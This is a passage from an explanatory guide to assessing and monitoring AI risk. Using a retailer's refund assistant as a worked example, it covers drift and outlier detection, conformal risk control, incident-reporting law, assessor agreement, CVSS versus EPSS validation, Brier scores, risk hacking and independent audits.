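Checking weekly totals is better for detecting small, lasting changes, although the retailer may learn of them up to a week later. With a threshold of four standard errors, the weekly check has a 72 percent chance of catching the rise and gives about one false alarm in 15 years. Real traffic varies more than this calculation assumes, for example after Christmas, so false alarms would be more frequent unless the retailer compares each week with the same season in earlier years.

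A change in inputs is an unreliable sign of a change in risk. More refund requests in January may be harmless, while a model update can make the assistant much worse without changing customers' questions. A thief who has 50 conversations in a month won't noticeably change the average across 80,000 conversations.

Outlier detection looks for individual conversations that differ from those in the assessment. A program converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the distance to the nearest assessed conversation. Suppose the retailer sets the cutoff so that 1 percent of ordinary conversations exceed it. If five conversations a day are truly new and the detector catches four of them, it also flags 27 ordinary ones, so about one flag in eight is correct.

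A lower cutoff would catch more new conversations and produce more false alarms. Anthropic faces the same choice with the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5. It gave them a larger "safety margin" than earlier models' classifiers had, so they block more harmless requests but are more likely to stop harmful ones.

The retailer can also monitor incident rates, which measure harm more directly, but only after it has happened. It expects about 108 wrong refunds a week, with a standard deviation of about 10 from chance alone. If the true rate doubled, a weekly count would almost certainly show it, as long as staff find most wrong refunds. Changes in the rate of rare harms take much longer to detect. If disclosures rose from one a year to ten, there would still be a 43 percent chance of seeing none in the next month.

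A detector's miss rate depends on the size and kind of the change, so a figure from another company's system is a poor guide. The retailer can test its own detector by running it on a period when nothing changed and counting the false alarms, then mixing in conversations from a different kind of shop and counting how many it catches. After an alarm, someone should review the conversations before the retailer applies a default. If a review costs $200, a false alarm costs much less than the $12,000 or $20,000 for four weeks of restrictions. But the lowest threshold in the table is still a poor choice, because reviewing its 332 false alarms a year would cost about $66,000.

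### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control uses past data to set a limit on expected loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a method that works with any model, as long as the system has a setting that makes it more or less cautious. For the refund assistant, the setting could be the amount above which staff review a refund. The method has four steps:

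1. Collect *n* past cases and work out the loss that each setting would have caused in each case.
2. Choose *B*, the largest possible loss in one case, and α, the highest acceptable expected loss.
3. For each setting, calculate (total loss + *B*) ÷ (*n* + 1).
4. Use the least cautious setting for which the result is no more than α.

Suppose the retailer has 999 past refund requests. It pays at most $200 per refund, will accept an expected loss of $1 per request, and assumes that staff catch every wrong refund they review.

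| Staff review refunds above | Wrong refunds paid without review | Result of step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $2,240 | $2.44 |
| $100 | $1,500 | $1.70 |
| $50 | $800 | $1.00 |
| $20 | $250 | $0.45 |

The retailer should therefore review refunds above $50. For 100,000 refund requests a year, the expected annual loss is at most $100,000 with this review, compared with about $224,000 without any review.

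The extra $200 in the formula is the largest loss the next request could cause. Together with the 999 past requests, the next one makes 1,000. If their order carries no information, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to come last, so the next request's expected loss is the average over all 1,000. That average is at most $1, even if the next request causes the full $200 loss.

The guarantee depends on the data being exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that practical data may not meet this condition. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of past data and the next case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. So a retailer with an unlucky sample of 999 requests could choose too lenient a limit and lose more than $1 per request all year.

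Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In one, a model marked growths in medical images, and the target was to miss no more than 10 percent of each growth on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed an average of 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10 percent. In every task, the researchers split one dataset at random into past and new cases, which made the two groups exchangeable by design. The results therefore don't show how the method performs when conditions change.

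If the retailer knows how the mix of requests has changed, it can reweight the past data. Suppose requests with a photographed receipt rise from 20 to 40 percent of all requests. Each past request of this kind then counts twice, and every other request counts 0.75 times. If $600 of the $800 in losses came from photographed receipts, the result at the $50 limit rises from $1.00 to $1.75 for such a request. The retailer would have to lower the review limit, probably to $20.

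Reweighting past requests works only if each kind of request still goes wrong as often as before. If photographed receipts are more common because criminals have a better forgery tool, a score based on past requests will underestimate how many are fake, however those requests are weighted.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a bound that holds for any change in conditions. For each past case, it adds the maximum loss times the total variation distance between that case and the new one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. With 999 past requests and a distance of 1 percent for each, the bound is nearly $2,000 per request, which is useless because no refund exceeds $200.

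If the past requests are independent and come from the same conditions, a simpler argument gives a much tighter bound. At worst, a distance of 1 percent means 1 percent of requests go from no loss to a $200 loss, which adds $2. The retailer's limit of $1 would become $3, so even a small change could triple the expected loss. The retailer also can't know the distance for a change it hasn't noticed.

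The address tool also breaks other conditions. A redirected parcel may be worth more than $200, so the old maximum loss no longer applies. None of the 999 past requests involved a parcel that the assistant had redirected. The method also requires that more caution never increase the loss. A lower review limit could increase losses if it gave staff so many refunds and address changes to review that they began approving them without looking. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever limit the user chose for it.

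Conformal risk control is therefore a good way to choose a safeguard's setting while the assessed conditions hold. When a trigger occurs, the retailer should treat both the score and the guarantee as expired.

### Legal duties after an incident

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report them within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws are about catastrophic harms, such as deaths after someone steals a model or developers lose control of it, so developers would not have to report a wrong refund.

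Neither law requires a new risk assessment just because an incident has occurred, so a developer could report an incident on time and leave its old risk estimate in place. SB 53 does require large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model.

The EU's AI Act requires more for high-risk systems. Under Article 73, a provider that reports a serious incident must investigate it without delay, assess its risk and take corrective action. Under Article 43, a substantially modified system must undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements.

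The refund assistant is probably not high-risk under the Act, but if the retailer has customers in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to their records. The retailer must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning that the assistant has disclosed personal data, unless the disclosure is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the retailer had to carry out a data protection impact assessment before launch, Article 35 also requires it to review that assessment, where necessary, when the risk changes. Letting the assistant change addresses could require such a review even if no parcel has gone missing.

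## Checking whether a score works

Rescoring the refund assistant on schedule does little good if the scoring method is poor. Piorkowski and colleagues list properties that a good risk metric should have, five of which can be turned into practical checks. A reliable metric gives the same value for an unchanged system, no matter who measures it. A valid metric measures what the assessor wants to know. If a metric is significant, a difference between two scores reflects a meaningful difference in risk. If it is monotonic, making the system safer improves the score. An explainable score shows how each component contributed to the total.

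| Check | Property | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Do assessors agree? | Reliable | Two people score the assistant 6.8 and 8.1 from the same documents |
| Does repetition give the same score? | Reliable | An assessor changes a rating months later with no new evidence |
| How does each input affect the score? | Monotonic, explainable | A better safeguard raises the score, or one guess decides the result |
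| Do later incidents match the score? | Valid | Systems rated High have no more incidents than those rated Low |
| Does the score improve decisions? | Significant | A team that follows the scores prevents no more harm than one that picks at random |

### Agreement between assessors

Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose two assessors each label 10 of 100 systems High and 90 Low. If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 82. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

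kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the assessors agree on 82 systems, kappa is 0. If they agree on 92, it is 0.56, and perfect agreement gives 1.

The longest record comes from software security. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 users of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to score common kinds of flaw with version 3.1. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70 percent said the attack came over the network and 30 percent said it was local. Users also disagreed about Scope, the rating for whether damage can spread beyond the flawed component, splitting roughly 60 to 40 on all five flaws analysed.

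Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30 percent of participants had never read them. Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had found troublesome, so disagreement across all of CVSS is probably smaller. Version 4.0 has since replaced Scope with separate questions about connected systems. It still includes a question about user interaction, which about 40 percent of participants got wrong for one flaw. OWASP also seems to have got it wrong in its goal-manipulation example.

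Studies of AI rubrics from 2026 measure agreement between assessors with several statistics, all of which are 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for little or none. Assessors agree most when they can look up the answer. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating 60 percent of the time and were within one level 97 percent of the time. Kappa, one of the agreement statistics, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily it penalised near misses. Most disagreements arose where documents described a control but nothing showed that software enforced it.

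Raters agree much less on how likely or how severe a harm would be. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI replies about mental health. Their agreement was 0.16 on the likelihood of harm and 0.19 on its severity, and they disagreed most about the highest-stakes replies. Much of the disagreement came from different views of AI's proper role, so more careful reading would not have removed it. Averaging the three ratings raises reliability to about 0.4, but the average may not match any expert's view.

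Clearer instructions probably help graders agree. *MedSkillAudit* (2026) had two experts audit 75 skills for AI agents in medical research. They gave the same rank to only 37 percent of the skills, and the paper notes that they had no shared reference examples to calibrate against. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) had language models grade the seriousness of omissions in AI-written clinical notes. Agreement (kappa) was 0.66 for two models with a written rubric and 0.18 for a different pair without one, though some of the gap may come from the choice of models. The rubric also made both graders harsher, and greater agreement doesn't show that the harsher grades were right.

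Even with a rubric, automated judges have trouble when the wording alone doesn't determine the score. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, their agreement was between 0.53 and 0.71 on categories with explicit verbal cues, such as doses, but 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medicines, which call for clinical judgment.

The retailer can run its own check with just two people. They score the assistant separately, compare their answers question by question, and rewrite any question they understood differently.

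### Stability on repetition

Nine months after the first survey, Wunder and colleagues asked 59 of the participants to score two of the same flaws again. Sixty-eight percent changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed, 27 upwards and 24 downwards. The nearly even split suggests that people were inconsistent rather than simply more cautious.

Test results vary too, so the retailer needs to know how much variation to expect. If a test of 3,000 conversations produces 45 flags, a second test of 3,000 new conversations should usually produce about 26 to 64. If it produces 80, chance probably isn't the reason, and the retailer should look for a change in the assistant, the judge or the mix of conversations. Running the judge again on the original transcripts would show how much of the variation comes from the judge.

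### Sensitivity to each input

The retailer's score is an expected loss of $558,000 a year. Suppose the retailer stops any assistant that scores above $750,000. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Range tried | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's false-positive rate | 1.4% to 0.5% | $378,000 to $780,000 |
| Judge's detection rate | 100% to 70% | $535,000 to $623,000 |
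| Prior for disclosures | Past experience to uniform | $263,000 to $891,000 |
| Cost of a disclosure | $1,000 to $3,000 | $392,000 to $725,000 |
| Cost of a wrong refund | $30 to $50 | $502,000 to $614,000 |

Only the false-positive rate and the prior can change the decision by themselves, so the retailer should spend its next research money on those. It should also test changes to several inputs at once. A false-positive rate of 0.7 percent or a disclosure cost of $3,000 would each leave the total below the limit, but together they would push it over, to $858,000.

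The retailer can test whether the score is monotonic by making a change whose effect on risk it knows. Adding a reliable safeguard should lower the score, and planting a fault should raise it. Version 0.5 of AIVSS failed a test like this because adding a powerful agent to a severe flaw could lower the score.

### Agreement with later incidents

A score can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Security teams often use CVSS to decide which flaws to repair first, assuming that attackers will use the worst ones. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, instead estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model calculates it from past attacks, published attack code and other data, and updates it daily.

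In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, who helped develop EPSS, scored published flaws on 1 December 2022 and then looked at which ones attackers tried to exploit that month.

| Repair every flaw with | Share of all flaws to repair | Share of exploited flaws covered |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% |
| EPSS, same amount of work | about 15% | 90.4% |
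| CVSS 7.0 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| EPSS 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% |

Repairing 15 percent of flaws at random would cover about 15 percent of the exploited ones, so CVSS did better than chance but much worse than EPSS. This shows that severity is a poor substitute for probability. CVSS is meant to measure only severity, so the result doesn't make it a bad measure. The test also has gaps, because the sensors that recorded attacks were mostly on internet-facing networks, could detect only attacks they had been programmed to recognise, and counted failed attempts as well as successful ones.

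Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues judged EPSS much less favourably in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). They looked up EPSS scores for 1,226 flaws from before each was added to the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Only 19.9 percent had ever reached 0.5, and 22.4 percent had no score.

The missing scores are a weakness, since EPSS gives no warning about a flaw it hasn't scored. But a threshold of 0.5 is too strict. If 1,000 flaws each have a 10 percent chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 100 of them, and even a perfect forecaster would have given each of them only 0.1. The scores also go back to May 2021, before the version that Jacobs and colleagues tested. A study of exploited flaws alone can count missed warnings but not false alarms. For example, in a set of 600 Microsoft flaws, CVSS gave at least 7.0 to 12 of the 13 that were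 exploited, but also to more than half of the whole set.

A fair test also needs incidents that weren't used to train the score. Jacobs and colleagues trained their model on data up to October 2022 and tested it on data from December. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) reports that IronMiner, a score from Lockheed Martin, identifies 87.3 percent of the high-threat flaws in the same government catalogue. Lockheed Martin trained IronMiner to predict which flaws are in that catalogue, so the figure is weak evidence about new flaws unless the company held back some of the catalogued flaws for testing.

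### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10 percent probability happen about 10 percent of the time, events given 60 percent happen about 60 percent of the time, and so on. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better.

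Suppose the retailer forecasts, for each of ten weeks, whether the assistant will pay more than 120 wrong refunds. Two of the weeks have sales. The assistant exceeds the limit in one sale week and one ordinary week.

| Forecast | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in ordinary weeks, 60% in sale weeks | (7 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.16 + 0.36) ÷ 10 | 0.14 |
| 20% every week | (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 | 0.16 |
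| 0% in ordinary weeks, 100% in sale weeks | (1 + 1) ÷ 10 | 0.20 |

The second row is the baseline to beat, because anyone who knew the overall rate could have made that forecast. The third forecaster was right about sales but too confident, and did worse than someone who ignored sales. Ten weeks are far too few to show which method is best.

EPSS had a Brier score of 0.0162, which Jacobs and colleagues call very low. The score is low mostly because exploitation is rare. Attackers tried to exploit about 4 percent of flaws that month, so forecasting 4 percent for every flaw would have scored about 0.04. EPSS cut that error by more than half, which describes its performance better than the raw score does. The researchers also plotted its forecasts against the observed rates, and the two matched closely.

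### When there are almost no outcomes

Catastrophes are too rare for this kind of check. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 100 a year under one model and 1 in 10,000 under another. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 90 percent under the first model and 99.9 percent under the second, so seeing ten such years barely favours the second. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to favour it by 20 to 1, and AI systems would have changed many times by then.

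In a report on their workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues contrast AI risk scores with flood models, which insurers can check against flood records. Near misses involving AI could help test the scores, but the records are poor. Reports of the same kind of cyberattack differ widely on the damage, and databases of software flaws rarely record whether AI played a part.

The workshop participants proposed partial checks, including sensitivity analysis and testing whether the inputs rank in the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. The ranking test uses Shapley values, which divide a change in the result among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change. Suppose AI raises an insurer's estimate of attacks from 60 to 90 a year and of their chance of success from 6 to 12 percent, and each successful attack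 causes a loss of $1.5 million. The expected annual loss rises by $10.8 million.

| Order of changes | Due to more attacks | Due to more successes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks first | $2.7 million | $8.1 million |
| Successes first | $5.4 million | $5.4 million |
| Average (Shapley value) | $4.05 million | $6.75 million |

If another group of experts also finds that the success rate matters more, the insurer can be more confident about where to put its safeguards. But the two groups can easily agree even if the model leaves out the most dangerous kind of attack.

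Testing one step of the model against an experiment gives stronger evidence. Suppose one assumption in the model is that AI raises a novice's chance of completing a hacking task from 5 to 15 percent. The model then predicts about 30 successes among 200 novices using AI in a randomised trial. If only 16 succeed, the 15 percent figure is probably too high. The insurer should make this comparison before it adds the trial's data to the model, because otherwise it would be testing the model against data already used to build it. The trial doesn't show how many novices would attempt a real attack.

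Participants also wanted modellers to keep a list of assumptions, with the evidence and confidence for each. Someone can then see which estimates to revisit when a more capable system or a new kind of attack appears.

When a model relies on expert judgment, another check is how well those experts forecast related questions. The ForecastBench benchmark compares how well people and AI systems forecast, but Jackson and colleagues note that it has not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

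### Usefulness for the decision

Companies repair only about 15 percent of their open software flaws in a month, according to research that Jacobs and colleagues cite. A useful score therefore has to pick out a small group of flaws. Koscinski and colleagues found that a team using CVSS to select the top 20 of the 600 Microsoft flaws would get 198, because so many had the same score. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four scoring systems they compared. Hellsten and colleagues also found strong disagreement among four systems they applied to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015. A team's choice of scoring system may thus affect its repairs more than small differences between scores do.

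The fairest way to test a score is to keep the amount of work fixed and count the harm prevented. If the retailer's staff can review 500 refund requests a week, a random selection will contain about 28 wrong refunds. The score is clearly worth using if the 500 requests with the highest risk scores contain 80, but it isn't worth the trouble if they contain 30. The comparison of EPSS and CVSS is similar, but it uses past data. A trial that assigned different scoring systems to different companies would be more convincing.

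### Risk hacking

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall warn of risk hacking in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. This is a particular concern because the Act leaves providers to assess many of their own systems and the European Commission has not prescribed a method for calculating risk.

A company can make its score look better by choosing how to define the risk. For example, it can report a one-in-a-million chance of a disclosure per conversation instead of a 63 percent chance per year, though these are the same risk for a system that has a million conversations a year. It can also test so little that it finds no failures, or run several tests and publish only the best result.

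The more assessors disagree, the more a company can lower its risk score by choosing among them. Suppose a system's correct score is 7.2, which is High, and assessors' scores vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.4. A company that hires five assessors and publishes the lowest score will get about 6.7 on average, which is Medium, even if every assessor is honest.

People also choose inputs to get the score they want. One participant in the survey by Wunder and colleagues admitted arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the attack route to get the Low score they thought the flaw deserved. That person may have been right about the flaw, but someone selling a product could use the same method to make it look safer than it is.

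Most of these tricks fail if the company has to commit itself before testing. The retailer can publish the event it will count, the rubric version, the number of conversations and the assessor's name, and then report every test it runs. It still has an incentive to define the event favourably, so someone else should approve the definition.

### Independent scoring

Piorkowski and colleagues note that external assessments take more time, money and effort than internal ones and may expose proprietary information, but that internal ones raise doubts about objectivity. American banks use both for their financial models. A group inside the bank that is independent of the model's developers has to assess the model, and outside examiners then use the results.

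Jackson and colleagues report several proposals for making outside checks easier to trust. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit it, and assigning evaluators at random would stop developers from picking lenient ones. Developers could build the first version of a risk model, and outsiders could challenge it with their own information. The public could see the main findings, but only trusted technical bodies would see the detailed scenarios, numbers and parts of the model's structure that might help an attacker. Legal protection for people who disclose an unfixed risk in good faith would remove one reason to keep quiet. Participants also wanted a neutral third party to help organisations share information, and pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

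Independent auditors aren't necessarily competent. New York City requires independent bias audits of AI hiring tools, but Piorkowski and colleagues point out that the law doesn't set qualifications for the auditors or a passing score.

For the refund assistant, a modest outside check would be enough. An assessor not chosen by the retailer could read the 45 flagged conversations and a random sample of the others, after the retailer has removed customers' names and addresses. Disclosures are harder to recognise without those details, so the assessor may need to examine some of the original records on the retailer's premises, under a confidentiality agreement.
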